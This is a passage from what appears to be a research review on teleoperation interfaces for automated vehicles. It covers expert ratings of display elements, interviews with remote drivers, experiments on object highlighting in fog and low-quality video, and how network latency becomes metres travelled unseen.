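| Charge or fuel level | 4 of 10 | 3.5 | 2 of 10 |
| Expected paths of other road users | 1 of 9 | 3 | 6 of 9 |
| Weather | 0 of 9 | 3 | 2 of 9 |
| Communication state | 3 of 9 | 2 | 1 of 9 |
| Task objectives | 0 of 10 | 2 | 0 of 10 |

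Objects and obstacles were the only requirement that everyone put on the main screen. The scenario probably contributed to this, since an obstacle was the reason for the call. But Wolf and colleagues' experts, who had no particular scene in mind, also rated marked obstacles highly.

Opinions on traffic rules, such as speed limits and restricted zones, were more divided. Six of the ten participants rated them 4 or 5, and three rated them 1 or 2. Data from infrastructure was rated higher, with eight of nine participants giving it a 4 or 5. This is information sent by roadside equipment, such as the state of a traffic light or a notice of construction ahead. It would reach the operator even when a parked lorry hides the light from every camera, so a high rating for it does not show that participants wanted the light highlighted in the video. However, it requires the junction to have a transmitter.

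Where people put a card and how they rated it are two different judgements. Seven participants gave the state of the other sensors a 5, yet seven also put it on the second screen. They presumably wanted to check whether the laser scanner was working without looking at it all the time. Wolf and colleagues' three-step scale measured importance for a permanent display, so it could not separate the two judgements.

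The cut from 80 requirements to 20 leaves out fewer than 60, because several of the 20 are whole categories. "Communication state" alone can cover bandwidth, signal strength, its trend and the mobile carriers. Graf and Hussmann report 193 ratings out of a possible 200 from ten people rating 20 items. Ten people choosing freely from 80 cards would be unlikely to agree so closely, so the researchers probably merged the choices afterwards. The card sort is therefore better evidence of which screen each item belongs on than of what a designer can leave out.

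Graf and Hussmann also report that the ratings differ significantly from an even spread. Their chi-square tests treat the 193 ratings as independent, although the ratings come from ten people, and one requirement has eleven ratings. The test of the main-screen ratings shows that people used some of the five grades more often than others, but not that they agreed about any one requirement.

### Showing the delay or its consequence

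Communication state came near the bottom of the list, while the vehicle's position corrected for latency had a median of 4. If each person placed each card once, at least six of the ten put the corrected position on the main screen and the communication state on the second screen.

One interpretation is that people care more about seeing the delay's effect than knowing its size. This would make sense because a moving car is ahead of where the video shows it. An operator given a latency figure has to work out how far ahead while steering, and again whenever the speed changes. An outline of the car at its estimated current position removes the need for this calculation.

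The card sort supports this less directly than it seems to. The interview list describes communication state as bandwidth, signal strength and mobile carrier, which measure network quality. It includes latency only as a correction to the vehicle's predicted position and stopping point. Participants could not choose between a latency figure and a corrected position because there was no card for the latency figure.

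People may also have valued the correction itself less than the gap suggests. "Vehicle position" without any mention of latency had a median of 3.5, close to the corrected version's 4. The two versions differed more in placement. Five people put the plain version on the main screen, and eight put the corrected one there.

Ratings for communication state, which had a median of 2, were also split. Six people gave it a 1 or 2, three gave it a 5, and nobody chose a rating in between. Perhaps the three were thinking of a failing link and the six of a working one. An operator has little use for a signal indicator that always shows four bars, but if it drops to one, they may want to slow down before the picture freezes. A predictive display cannot replace the indicator because its predictions depend on recent data.

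Graf also seems to have considered the latency figure useful. Graf later used these results to design a takeover interface, which shows the latency to and from the vehicle near the speed on the main screen, although eight of the nine participants had put communication state on the second screen.

### What observation and interviews with operators add

For *Driving from a Distance*, Tener and Lanir (2022) observed several remote operation sessions and interviewed 14 experts. Observation has an advantage over interviews in a simulator because researchers can see difficulties that operators no longer notice.

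The study groups the difficulties into six categories. DriveU.auto's *Teleoperation Interfaces* (2022) summarises them and the displays that Tener and Lanir suggest. DriveU.auto sells connections for remote operation and supported the research, so it has a commercial interest in the findings about video and network quality. The table lists each suggestion beside the difficulty it fits best, though several would help with more than one.

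| Difficulty | What operators miss or struggle with | Suggested display |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sensing | Acceleration, slope, resistance in the wheel and pedals | Colours that change with the force on the pedals and passengers; the path for the current wheel angle, drawn on the road |
| Cognition and perception | Depth, orientation, effort of building a picture of the scene | Colours for distance; the reason for the request; speed limits and closed detours; suggestions from the vehicle's software |
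| Video and communication quality | Sharp, smooth and current images | Indicators of network quality, latency and frame rate |
| Impaired visibility | Peripheral vision, a viewpoint they can move | Calibrated cameras, with overlapping images joined into one |
| Interaction with people | Contact with passengers, police and other drivers | None specific |
| Lack of sound | Sirens, horns, engine and road noise | None specific |

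The first row comes from a habit of remote drivers. One participant said that every remote driver they had seen asked the passengers "How was the turn?" afterwards. The driver can see that the car stayed in its lane but cannot tell whether the passengers had to hold on. A speed readout is not enough to judge this, because the same speed can be gentle on one bend and rough on another. None of the ten people who sorted cards for Graf and Hussmann had relevant experience of driving an automated vehicle remotely, and their list of 80 has no card for the force on passengers.

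Tener and Lanir prefer to show the path a steering angle will produce rather than the angle itself, because a picture of a steering wheel on the screen adds to the operator's mental effort. They would draw the path as curved lines on the road, much as reversing cameras do. For delay, however, they suggest displaying latency, frame rate and network quality directly.

The interviews give a reason for wanting the figures. According to DriveU.auto, five of eight participants said that higher latency made drivers steer too much or too little and even affected how they used the pedals. One participant put the limit for remote driving at 200 to 250 milliseconds and found a constantly changing delay tiring to the point of dizziness. A driver can learn to steer a little early for a steady delay, but not for one that changes from second to second. A single number for the current latency would show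 this variation badly. A graph of the past half minute might show it better, though Tener and Lanir's suggestions are not that detailed.

Some of these suggestions fit remote assistance as well as remote driving. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compares ways to guide automated vehicles past roadworks, takes three of them from Tener and Lanir: emphasising the reason for the takeover, giving information about the road, and offering suggestions from the software. It included the automated suggestions only where the operator planned a path. The displays for pedal force and wheel angle would be of little use to a remote assistant, who doesn't use pedals or a wheel. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), which presents an interface for giving the vehicle commands, also lists misjudging speed, acceleration and depth among the particular challenges of remote driving.

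The 2022 study illustrates its suggestions with design examples but does not test them with operators, so there is stronger evidence for the difficulties than for the remedies. For example, being unable to judge depth is a real problem for drivers, but colouring cars by distance might confuse them if red also means danger elsewhere on the screen.

### Drivers with experience on public roads

*How well do drivers adapt to remote operation?* (2024), a conference paper published by the IEEE, covers people whose main job was remote driving. Hardin, Salvini and colleagues, most of them computer scientists at the University of Oxford, contacted 35 people and received 16 completed questionnaires from drivers at five companies, mostly operating in Germany and the United States. Fifteen of these drivers drove passenger vehicles and one drove heavy goods vehicles. The researchers then interviewed four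 drivers from three companies for about half an hour each.

Sixty-nine percent found remote driving more stressful than sitting in a test car as a safety driver, and nobody found it less stressful. One driver estimated that 100 kilometres of remote driving in dense traffic took as much concentration as 1,000 kilometres in the car at ten times the speed. The comparison is more a figure of speech than a measurement, but it explains why drivers mostly keep to sessions of an hour or two.

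Most of the questions about displays came up in the interviews, so the answers below come from four people at most.

Latency remained the largest challenge even for experienced drivers. Some said they had adapted to it after one or two drives, others after two months. One driver said stressful situations are much like those in ordinary driving, but slower reaction times can make them difficult. Because the video is delayed, a child who steps out between parked cars is already further into the road than the picture shows.

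Complete network loss troubled the drivers differently, because the vehicle's emergency system takes over and may leave them with nothing to do. One described feeling "completely disempowered" until the connection returned. A latency display would not help then, but one driver found a separate telephone link useful for talking to passengers or police while the data connection was down. A display could perhaps also show whether the car has stopped and where, if the backup link can carry that information.

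Even when a poor connection doesn't drop, the system compresses the video more heavily, which makes the scene harder to make out. Drivers reported eye strain from trying to identify small objects, even at high resolution. Abstraction should work better than highlighting in these conditions, though the drivers did not compare the two.

The drivers also valued knowing the streets, partly because they could predict where the connection was likely to be weak. Graf and Hussmann's participants had asked for nearly the same information, the future trend of the signal strength. A map with weak areas marked would give new drivers this knowledge on their first day, and would be more useful than an indicator that falls only once the car is already in a weak area.

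Wide-angle lenses were another problem because they bend the edges of the picture, which drivers have to correct for mentally. One driver would have preferred several narrow cameras joined into one image, but acknowledged that these cost more to install and maintain. Tener and Lanir had also recommended joining overlapping camera images. Drivers liked having a camera in the centre of the car and views arranged where the mirrors would be, and in some situations they could see more than from the driver's seat. T-junctions remained difficult because remote drivers cannot lean forward to see past a parked van, as they normally would in the car.

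One driver thought augmented reality (graphics drawn over the video) should be a top priority for developers. Marking objects could make up for some lens distortion, and other overlays could show expected acceleration and braking. Drivers of heavy goods vehicles wanted an alert when the vehicle starts to roll, because slow movement is hard to notice on video.

Yet the drivers also felt that their current views and alerts were enough to detect stressful events such as a cyclist changing lanes. Both opinions can be right if highlighting is meant to reduce effort rather than reveal what drivers would otherwise miss. In that case, an experiment that only counts missed cyclists might overlook a benefit that would appear if it measured fatigue after an hour.

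The interviewees disagreed about sound. Three found it useful, and one of them said it gave a feeling of better control. Sound can also reveal an emergency vehicle before the cameras do. In the questionnaire, the most common wishes for feeling present in the car included more sound and less noise from the workplace.

Sound has another advantage over most of the elements in these lists. The drivers complained that remote driving is hard partly because they receive all information visually. Every box, figure and line added to the screen increases this visual load, so an engine note or a warning tone might be a less demanding way to convey some information.

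### What drivers report and what they do

The main reason to be careful with working drivers' opinions is that drivers adapt. Vay, which runs a remotely driven car-sharing service, provides some evidence of how this happens. In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) counted how often a safety driver in the car had to step in while 25 of Vay's remote drivers trained on public roads in Las Vegas. Interventions became much rarer over each driver's first 400 kilometres and then levelled off. One driver in the Oxford study said adapting to latency took about 500 kilometres, which is surprisingly close.

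The records also show what new drivers found difficult. In 35 of the 183 interventions, the remote driver had braked too late for a sign or a traffic light. Drivers with less than 200 kilometres of experience accounted for 27 of the 35, and in 25 of those 27 cases they had recognised the stop sign or light and called it out, but did not brake hard or early enough.

A highlighted sign would probably have changed little in these 25 cases. An overlay showing where the car will stop at the current braking force addresses the problem more directly, as would Tener and Lanir's cues for force. But the records may understate how often drivers miss signs, because the safety driver had no need to take the wheel when a driver overlooked a speed limit sign without consequence.

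Vay's workstation displays speed and latency and draws the planned path on the road. These drivers have seen those elements since training, so they had good reason not to name them when asked what was missing. An interviewer who hears no request for a latency display therefore cannot tell whether drivers find it useless or take it for granted. Having experts rate a full list, as Wolf and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

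### A 40-tonne truck with a dedicated connection

The Oxford study had only one truck driver in the questionnaire and one in the interviews, so it barely covers truck drivers' needs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration into the Needs and Requirements of the Remote Driver*, interviewed six remote drivers of a 40-tonne automated truck that carried goods between a logistics company and a Nissan factory in the north-east of England. When the automation reached its limit, the truck stopped and a remote driver took over through a 5G connection. The remote drivers had three screens with a view of about 180 degrees, and a safety driver stayed on board.

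Most of the difficulties the drivers described concerned the size of the truck. One driver found it hard to judge speed and distance on a flat screen, and even harder to judge how much room the truck took up. Another could not tell how much clearance the truck had on either side on a narrow road, because no camera pointed straight down beside it. Drivers lose sight of the end of the trailer in a tight reverse and cannot turn around to look. They also missed being able to feel whether a trailer was light or heavy.

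Li and colleagues report that the drivers asked for wide-angle mirrors, additional camera views, virtual reality for depth, and markers on the monitors to show where the vehicle is. The drivers also wanted movement in the seat or resistance in the wheel, and a quieter place to work, since the workstation stood on a warehouse floor. The markers resemble the path lines that Tener and Lanir suggest, but they serve a different purpose. A remote truck driver mainly needs to see the truck's edges, and a line down the middle of the predicted path would not show whether the trailer clears a gatepost.

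Unlike the drivers in the Oxford study, these drivers had to take over from automation. Requests for help appeared as a message in the bottom left corner of the screen. One driver wanted a sound as well, in case they were looking elsewhere, and another suggested a vibration that even someone watching a film would notice. Yet most said they would watch the road while the truck drove itself. They may have been cautious because the system was new to them, and they had time to watch because they had only one truck to look after. An operator responsible for ten vehicles could not watch them all and would depend much more on the alert.

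The five kinds of support that Li and colleagues list do not include a latency or signal indicator. The truck drove a limited route using spectrum reserved for shared access, and the safety driver took over in the few places where the connection failed. The remote drivers therefore had less reason to worry about losing the connection than someone remotely driving an empty car on a public network. Li and colleagues suggest repeating the interviews without a safety driver on board.

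The drivers found the truck better than expected, but both they and the university that interviewed them were taking part in the project that the truck belonged to. Their complaints are more informative than their praise, because nothing in the setting encouraged them to complain.

### Who counts as an expert

All these studies describe their participants as experts, experienced operators or professionals, but the participants' experience differs. Graf and Hussmann treated theirs as subject matter experts because they worked in automotive IT. Ten of the 18 interviewees and eight of the ten card sorters had steered a drone or something similar. None of the interviewees had driven an automated vehicle remotely, and the card sorters had no relevant experience of it either. They can say what data a car could provide, which may be why their list includes sensor reliability and mobile carriers,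 but they can only guess what an operator looks at during a turn.

Graf and Hussmann's card sorters rated network quality well below marked obstacles, as did Wolf and colleagues' 36 laypeople, whereas Wolf and colleagues' nine experts rated the two equally highly. The comparison is rough because the scales and wording differ. Still, one would expect people who have had a picture freeze while a car was moving to care more about the connection, whatever their profession.

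Interviewing experienced drivers also has limitations. Drivers who have used one workstation for months may find another layout worse simply because it is unfamiliar. Those who could not adapt have probably left the job and so did not answer the questionnaire. The Oxford team also found that some drivers hesitated to take part in a study that could draw attention to the drawbacks of remote operation, even when promised anonymity. Some companies use remote driving instead of automation, so their drivers may steer a car from the start of a trip and never take over in the middle of one. These drivers are a poor source on what an operator needs during takeover, the topic on which Wolf and colleagues' two groups disagreed most.

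Card sorters in the car industry put the vehicle's corrected position on the main screen, Tener and Lanir suggest drawing its path on the road, and truck drivers asked for markers to show where the vehicle is. All wanted the picture itself to show how the vehicle relates to the road. Because their backgrounds, vehicles and tasks differed, this need is unlikely to come from the habits of one group. Support for latency and signal indicators varies much more, and it is strongest among specialists who know what a bad connection is like.

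The evidence is also almost entirely about driving. Graf and Hussmann asked their participants to imagine steering, and the truck drivers steered. Hardin and colleagues recruited only people who control vehicles directly, and note that remote assistants may face difficulties of their own. To confirm that a bag is empty, an assistant may need to zoom in on it, view it from a second camera or see the software's confidence that it is a bag, but does not need to feel the brakes. Someone who has only driven is unlikely to think of asking for these display features.

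## Experiments on highlighting objects, signs and traffic lights

Highlighting is one of the few display elements that researchers have tested in controlled experiments. Several of these experiments concern remote assistance, which the interviews barely covered. Highlighting clearly helps when the video is poor, but the results are mixed in clear conditions. Almost all the experiments used highlighting boxes that were always correct.

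### How a highlight reaches the screen

A system takes four steps to outline a man standing at roadworks in the operator's video. It first detects him by finding camera pixels or laser scanner points that belong to one object. It then classifies the object as a pedestrian. Next, it aligns the result with the video. The operator sees a frame that is already a fraction of a second old, so the outline has to go where the man stood in that frame. Finally, the system draws the outline.

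Aligning boxes with objects is harder in remote operation than in a car. Schrank, Wendorff and Oehl (2024) point out in *Assisting the Remote Assistant* that sensor data needs much less bandwidth than video. An object's position could therefore reach the workstation before its image does. A cyclist at 17 kilometres per hour covers almost a metre in 200 milliseconds, so if the box and the video frame are that far apart, the box may surround empty road beside the cyclist. The vehicle can avoid this by drawing the boxes into the video before sending it, but then the operator cannot switch them off, and compression blurs them along with the rest of the image. If the workstation draws the boxes, it has to match each one to the right frame.

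| Step | What can go wrong | What the operator might see at the roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The software misses an object | Boxes around all the cones, but none around a worker half hidden by the excavator |
| Classification | The software gives an object the wrong label | A worker holding a stop sign, labelled as a permanent sign |
| Alignment | The box and the frame come from different moments | An outline one step ahead of the worker |
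| Drawing | Boxes overlap or enclose several objects | One box around two workers, only one of whom is directing traffic |

*Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes how boxes drawn around detected objects can confuse operators. An operator who sees one box around several pedestrians cannot tell whether the software has recognised all of them or only one. A shared box is even worse if it contains a pedestrian and a cyclist, who move at different speeds. Colouring the pixels of each object avoids some of this confusion, but the colour covers the object.

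Operators can spot some of these faults themselves, such as a displaced box, which is obvious when the worker next to it is in plain view. A missing box is much harder to notice, and in fog the operator may have no usable picture to check the other boxes against.

### An experiment with 37 people and 15 videos

Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner (2024), in *Evaluation of Different HMIs to Improve Operator Hazard Perception and User Experience*, tested highlighting boxes for remote driving. They seated 37 people in front of three large monitors with a steering wheel and pedals, and asked them to react as they would in real traffic. Each person watched 15 videos of about 30 seconds, recorded on real urban streets. Six videos contained no hazard. The other nine covered three types of hazard, each shown once without support, once with a box, and once with both a box and a warning sign.

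After each video, or as soon as they pressed the brake, participants rated how critical the situation was, from 0 to 10, and how difficult the task was, from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). They also named any hazard they had noticed.

Boxes lowered mean perceived difficulty from 2.74 to 2.18, and adding warning signs barely changed it (2.17). Perceived criticality was 4.10 without support, 4.26 with boxes and 4.32 with boxes and signs, but chance could easily explain such small differences (p = .610). The criticality result hardly counts against the boxes, because outlining a woman who steps into the road doesn't make the situation less dangerous.

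The effects depended on the type of hazard.

| Type of hazard | Example | Perceived difficulty | Correct identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible person who may step out | Pedestrian looking at a phone | Lower with a box; no significant change with a box and a warning | No significant difference |
| Sudden appearance | Woman stepping out between parked cars | Lower with either | No significant difference |
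| Clue to a hidden person | Toy car lying between parked cars | No significant difference | Better with highlighting |

Boxes made the task feel easier when hazards appeared suddenly but did not significantly improve identification, probably because most people notice a woman stepping out in front of them even without a box. For the toy car and similar clues, boxes helped people identify the hazard but did not make the task feel easier. A designer who looked only at the difficulty ratings would therefore drop the boxes in the one case where they measurably helped people find the hazard.

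Even there, six participants found the boxes misleading, and seven did not regard an empty pushchair or parked bicycles as a hazard. Srinivasan and colleagues attributed this to participants not understanding the context. A box around a toy car helps an operator to perceive the toy, but the operator still has to work out that a child may run after it.

Ratings of recorded video are weak evidence about driving. Pressing the brake ended the clip instead of slowing a vehicle, so nobody could stop too late or swerve into another lane. Participants also became less cautious over time, apparently because they knew the videos were not real driving. The researchers recorded reaction times and eye movements but did not analyse them in this paper, so the paper does not show whether highlighting boxes made people brake sooner. They also describe no trials in which a box was missing or marked the wrong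 thing, which would show what people overlook when they rely on boxes.

### Boxes in fog and on poor video

In two remote-assistance experiments at the German Aerospace Center, participants had to make a decision. In the first (Schrank, Wilbrink and colleagues, 2025, *Improving road user perception in adverse weather*), 34 people helped an automated vehicle turn left, with and without fog. Highlighting based on the vehicle's sensors reduced collisions and improved awareness, especially in fog.

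In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with 37 people and several camera views. An automated shuttle normally received the state of the traffic light by radio, but the signal had failed. Participants watched the oncoming cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a simulator, waited for a gap, and pressed a button to let the shuttle turn. In half the conditions, three-dimensional boxes marked the road users relevant to the turn. The table gives averages over all camera views, and the figures for clear weather are calculated from the published overall and fog averages.

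| Measure | Clear, no boxes | Clear, boxes | Fog, no boxes | Fog, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Distance to nearest oncoming vehicle (metres) | 27.2 | 26.9 | 18.8 | 26.3 |
| Mental demand (1 to 21) | 10.7 | 10.3 | 17.6 | 12.5 |
| Self-rated awareness (-14 to 46) | 24.7 | 26.5 | 10.6 | 23.9 |

The collision rates reach 1.5 for some participants, so they are probably collisions per turn rather than the share of turns with a collision. Either way, boxes cut collisions by almost three quarters in fog and made no real difference in clear weather. The collision rates are better evidence than the awareness scores, which are self-ratings.

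The fog limited visibility to 25 metres, which an oncoming car at 40 kilometres per hour covers in just over two seconds. Boxes therefore revealed road users whom the camera could not show at all. This is a different benefit from drawing attention to something already visible, and it depends on sensors that work in fog. The researchers acknowledge that fog can also impair a vehicle's sensors, but they describe no detection errors in the simulation. The result is best read as showing what boxes can achieve when detection is good.

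Participants took an average of 28.3 seconds to decide with boxes and 23.5 seconds without them. Schrank and colleagues suggest that people may have waited until they were sure they had found everyone with right of way, or that the boxes took extra effort to process. Waiting for the next suitable gap would also add several seconds. The delay is usually acceptable for a remote assistant, because the shuttle is standing still, but it would not be for a remote driver approaching the same junction.

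Clear weather may also explain why Brandt and colleagues found little benefit from highlighting. In their online study, 114 people watched videos of seven scenes in which an automated vehicle had stopped, including a blocked road and a junction with a construction site. One group saw boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, another saw them coloured in, a third saw both, and a fourth saw plain video. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the vehicle, in self-rated awareness or in trust. Brandt and colleagues suspect that the scenes were too ordinary for highlighting to be useful. Participants also had no decision to make, so the study could not have shown a benefit like the one in the fog experiments.

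A weak connection can degrade the video, as fog does. In an online study, Schrank, Wendorff and Oehl showed 117 people clips of city traffic at different resolutions, with and without an overlay of sensor data. The overlay's effect on what people perceived depended on the resolution, and the later fog study describes this as a gain in awareness when visibility was low. This fits the eye strain that working remote drivers reported. Highlighting could therefore switch on only when the picture deteriorates, though none of these experiments tested this.

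### Marking what the vehicle does not understand

The boxes in these experiments marked things the vehicle had recognised, whereas Graf (2024), in *Far Out*, marked the places where the vehicle's perception had probably failed. The software labels every pixel of the camera image with a class, such as road, car or sky. A neural network then generates an artificial image from those labels alone. Where the artificial image differs from the real one, the labels are probably wrong.

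For example, if the software has no class for traffic cones and labels them as something else, the artificial picture will not contain cones, and the mismatch reveals the error. The software discards mistakes that do not matter for driving, such as a bridge labelled as sky, and puts a warning symbol beside the others in the video. A large enough error also triggers the request for help. Graf hoped to warn operators up to seven seconds ahead, because earlier researchers had used data from a BMW test vehicle to predict failures that early with more than 80 percent accuracy.

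Graf tested the symbol in a driving simulator with 15 people who had never remotely controlled an automated vehicle. They looked at a four-way junction for 7 or 10 seconds, with or without the symbol. Roadworks that the vehicle could not identify blocked its path. The participants then answered factual questions about the scene and rated their workload.

Participants scored 40 percent after 7 seconds and 80 percent after 10 with the symbol, compared with 10 and 37.5 percent without it, although Graf gives the last figure as 50 percent in the discussion. Workload did not differ significantly, perhaps because a few seconds is too short for people to judge how demanding the task was.

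The differences in awareness are large, but they rest on very few answers. Graf's results table has only four or five awareness scores for each condition, although 15 people took part. All the scores fit a test with four questions, so the result after 7 seconds would be 8 correct answers out of 20 with the symbol and 2 out of 20 without it. Graf reports a significant effect (p = .002), but the degrees of freedom imply that the statistical test used complete data from only four people. Everyone also saw the same junction, so anyone who saw it more than once could have remembered the roadworks.

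Graf fixed the viewing time in advance and nobody took over the vehicle, so the experiment could not support the claim in Graf's summary that the method reduced takeover time. Graf had previously tested a different takeover display, which improved awareness but slowed takeovers, and people with higher awareness tended to take longer. The warning symbol might avoid this delay by showing operators where to look first. Testing this would require letting participants take over whenever they felt ready.

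### Signs and traffic lights

None of these studies tested a highlighted or abstracted sign or traffic light by itself, but the experts who rated display elements for remote driving gave signs and traffic lights 1.60 out of 2 each during takeover. The scenario in the fog experiment included a traffic light only because the light had failed.

Results for pedestrians and cars do not carry over easily to traffic lights. An operator who sees a box around a pedestrian knows where to look and can judge the rest from the picture. With a traffic light, the operator also needs to know its colour and whether it applies to the vehicle's lane. At a large junction, four or five lights may be in view, and outlining all of them would not help the operator tell which one applies.

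Some highlighting errors are also more serious than others. A box around a harmless bush takes a moment of the operator's attention, while a green symbol for a red light misleads the operator about the signal they are trying to read. An outline around the light carries less of this risk but does not help when glare or compression hides the colour. An experiment could compare plain video, outlines and symbols at the same junctions, including some where the software is wrong.

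### Wrong boxes and unmarked hazards

The main objection to highlighting is that people look at what the system marks and neglect everything else. They may also believe a label without checking it. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from visual search tasks and from drivers in their own cars, because the experiments with remote operators used correct boxes.

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a simple model to explain why cues help. Someone who searches for one target among *n* other objects needs on average *a* + *nT*/2 seconds, where *T* is the time to look at an object and reject it, and *a* is the time to confirm the target and respond. A perfect cue reduces this to *a* + *T*, because only one object needs checking. In an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, a cue cut the search time from 10 seconds to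 5. The researchers estimated *a* at 4.6 seconds and *T* at 0.33 seconds, so confirming and responding took almost all of the remaining time. People who trust the cue completely can save part of that time too, by not confirming the target.

Warden and colleagues had 56 people look for objects in a room through an augmented-reality headset, which showed an arrow pointing to the target, a small map with the target marked, or a picture of the target. For one group, the cue was wrong in 17 percent of trials. The arrow and the map helped more than the picture, but people were also most likely to follow the most effective cue without checking it. Making a highlight easier to use may therefore make its errors more harmful.

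Warden and colleagues also review military experiments in which soldiers searched for threats using cues in a headset. The cues helped the soldiers find marked targets but made them worse at detecting more important threats that had no cue. A review of head-up displays in aircraft similarly found that pilots were worse at noticing events outside the display when its symbols lined up with the scene, as a box in a video does. *The Commingled Division of Visual Attention* argues that graphics on car windscreens could also cause drivers to miss sudden threats.

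The closest test with road scenes is in *Effects of temporal and spatiotemporal cues on detection of dynamic road hazards* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and colleagues, 2021). In it, 100 people watched dashcam clips of near-collisions and pressed a key to show which side of the road the hazard was on. In some clips, a red ring flashed for a sixth of a second as the hazard began, either on the hazard or on a harmless object on the other side. People responded faster when the ring marked the hazard and missed more hazards when it marked the harmless object.

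The rings were wrong half of the time, far more often than a usable detector should be on an ordinary street. They also flashed only briefly, while a box usually follows its object for as long as the object is in view. A lasting box gives the operator more time to notice an error but also competes for attention longer. Wolfe and colleagues note that earlier simulator studies with boxes around hazards found no effect on younger drivers and some benefit for older ones, but those studies did not include wrong boxes.

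People do not always follow bad cues. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, neither reliable nor unreliable sound warnings made a significant difference to hazard detection, and the researchers concluded that drivers did not use them. A sound that only announces a hazard is probably easier to ignore than a ring around the wrong car, because it does not draw the driver's gaze to a particular place.

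Trust is harder to measure than missed hazards. Brandt and colleagues found a small overall effect of highlighting on complacency, meaning people's attitude to their duty to supervise the automation. But no two groups differed significantly, and the paper's table and discussion are inconsistent about which displays produced more complacency. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) covers displays of what an automated vehicle detects, predicts and plans. Participants showed signs of overtrust in general, and those who disliked a display also thought less of the vehicle's abilities. Viewers may therefore judge the automation partly by how good its graphics look.

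One of designers' two main replies to the objection is to mark only relevant objects, as the fog experiments did to avoid clutter. *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) provides some support for being selective. In this simulator study with 20 people in the driver's role, the effect of highlighting on awareness varied with traffic density and with the type and position of the object. But if the man in the yellow jacket has no box, the operator cannot tell whether the software classified him as irrelevant or failed to detect him. Putting a faint mark on every detected object and a strong one on the relevant objects would distinguish the two cases, but it would bring back some of the clutter.

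The other response is to show uncertainty, for example with a dashed outline around an object that the software has classified with low confidence. Graf's symbol is a version of this, but Graf compared it with no symbol, so the experiment does not show whether displaying uncertainty makes people rely less on the system's mistakes. Uncertainty marks also do not help when the software is wrong with high confidence, because a worker misclassified as a signpost would then get a solid outline.

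### When the vehicle asks because it is unsure

Wrong labels are a particular problem in remote assistance. Nick and Deml name resolving ambiguous perceptions as one of the tasks remote assistance can handle, and in those cases the software that draws the boxes is the same software that produced the ambiguous perception. Its average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy during a call.

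Any vehicle that requests help when its perception fails will send its assistant a higher share of mislabeled scenes than it encounters overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vehicle mislabels the decisive object in 10 out of 1,000 scenes, detects a problem in 8 of them and requests help. It also requests help in 12 other scenes, where the labels are right but the lane is closed. The label is then wrong in 1 percent of all scenes, but in 40 percent (8 of 20) of those that reach the assistant. The rings in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, half of which were wrong, may therefore not be so unrealistic for an assistant.

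A remote driver who uses highlighting for a whole trip mostly sees it work and may stop checking it, whereas a remote assistant who sees it mainly in difficult cases may learn to ignore it, even when it reveals a cyclist in the fog. Training could help if it covered both calls where the vehicle has stopped for a closed lane and calls where it has stopped for an object it cannot identify, because operators have more reason to trust the boxes in the first case. The display could also show which case applies by stating the reason for the request next to the boxes.

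A label can also undermine the reason for calling a human. If a vehicle stops for an object on the road and the screen already labels it "empty bag", an assistant who agrees after a glance adds very little. Marking the object without naming it would direct the assistant's attention without suggesting an answer. The assistant could view the software's guess after forming an opinion. This takes longer, but the vehicle is standing still, and the assistant's answer is only useful as a check if it is formed independently.

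The experiments hardly address this problem. In the fog study, the shuttle requested help because a signal had failed, and its perception of other road users was working. Brandt and colleagues likewise showed participants a system that detected objects perfectly. Only Graf tested a case in which the vehicle could not interpret the scene, and that experiment needs to be repeated with far more participants and at more than one junction.

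## Experiments on delay and on showing connection quality

Even a perfectly placed box marks where the man in the yellow jacket stood when the camera recorded him. By the time the operator sees the image, the man may have taken another half step, and a moving car has come closer to him. Researchers have run many driving experiments on the effects of this delay, and several groups have built displays that correct for it. Researchers have given much less attention to whether displaying a latency figure or a signal indicator helps.

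### Where the milliseconds go

Suppose the man steps into the lane while an operator is driving the car past the roadworks. At 20 frames per second, up to 50 milliseconds can pass before the camera takes its next picture. The vehicle's computer compresses the picture, and the network carries it to the workstation, which decodes it and displays it at the next screen refresh. Engineers call the delay up to this point glass-to-glass latency, because it runs from the glass of the lens to the glass of the screen. After the operator reacts, the brake command crosses the network back to the vehicle, which takes time to carry it out. The full loop delay is the sum of all these delays, excluding the operator's reaction time.

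The network often accounts for only a small part of the total delay. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) cites measurements in which a 4G connection added a median of 36 milliseconds compared with a cable, while the glass-to-glass latency was 150 to 200 milliseconds. The paper's own simulator ran on a single computer with no mobile network, yet a steering input took an average of 413 milliseconds to affect the picture on the screen. The vehicle's machinery can add more delay. On the real vehicle in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the network and the steering system together usually responded quickly but could take up to 750 milliseconds.

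A full row of signal bars does not guarantee that the picture is current, and a latency figure can also mislead. A workstation typically calculates latency by comparing the time stamp on a frame with its own clock, which leaves out delays before the stamp and after the comparison, such as the camera's exposure and the screen's refresh. If the figure changes only when a new frame arrives, it also stays at its last value when the picture freezes, which can falsely reassure the operator. A readout that counts up until the next frame arrives would avoid this.

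### From milliseconds to metres

At 50 kilometres per hour, raising the delay from 150 to 300 milliseconds increases the distance a car travels unseen by the operator from about 2.1 to 4.2 metres.

| Speed | Distance in 150 ms | Distance in 300 ms | Distance in 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km/h | 0.6 m | 1.3 m | 2.1 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.3 m | 2.5 m | 4.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 2.1 m | 4.2 m | 6.9 m |

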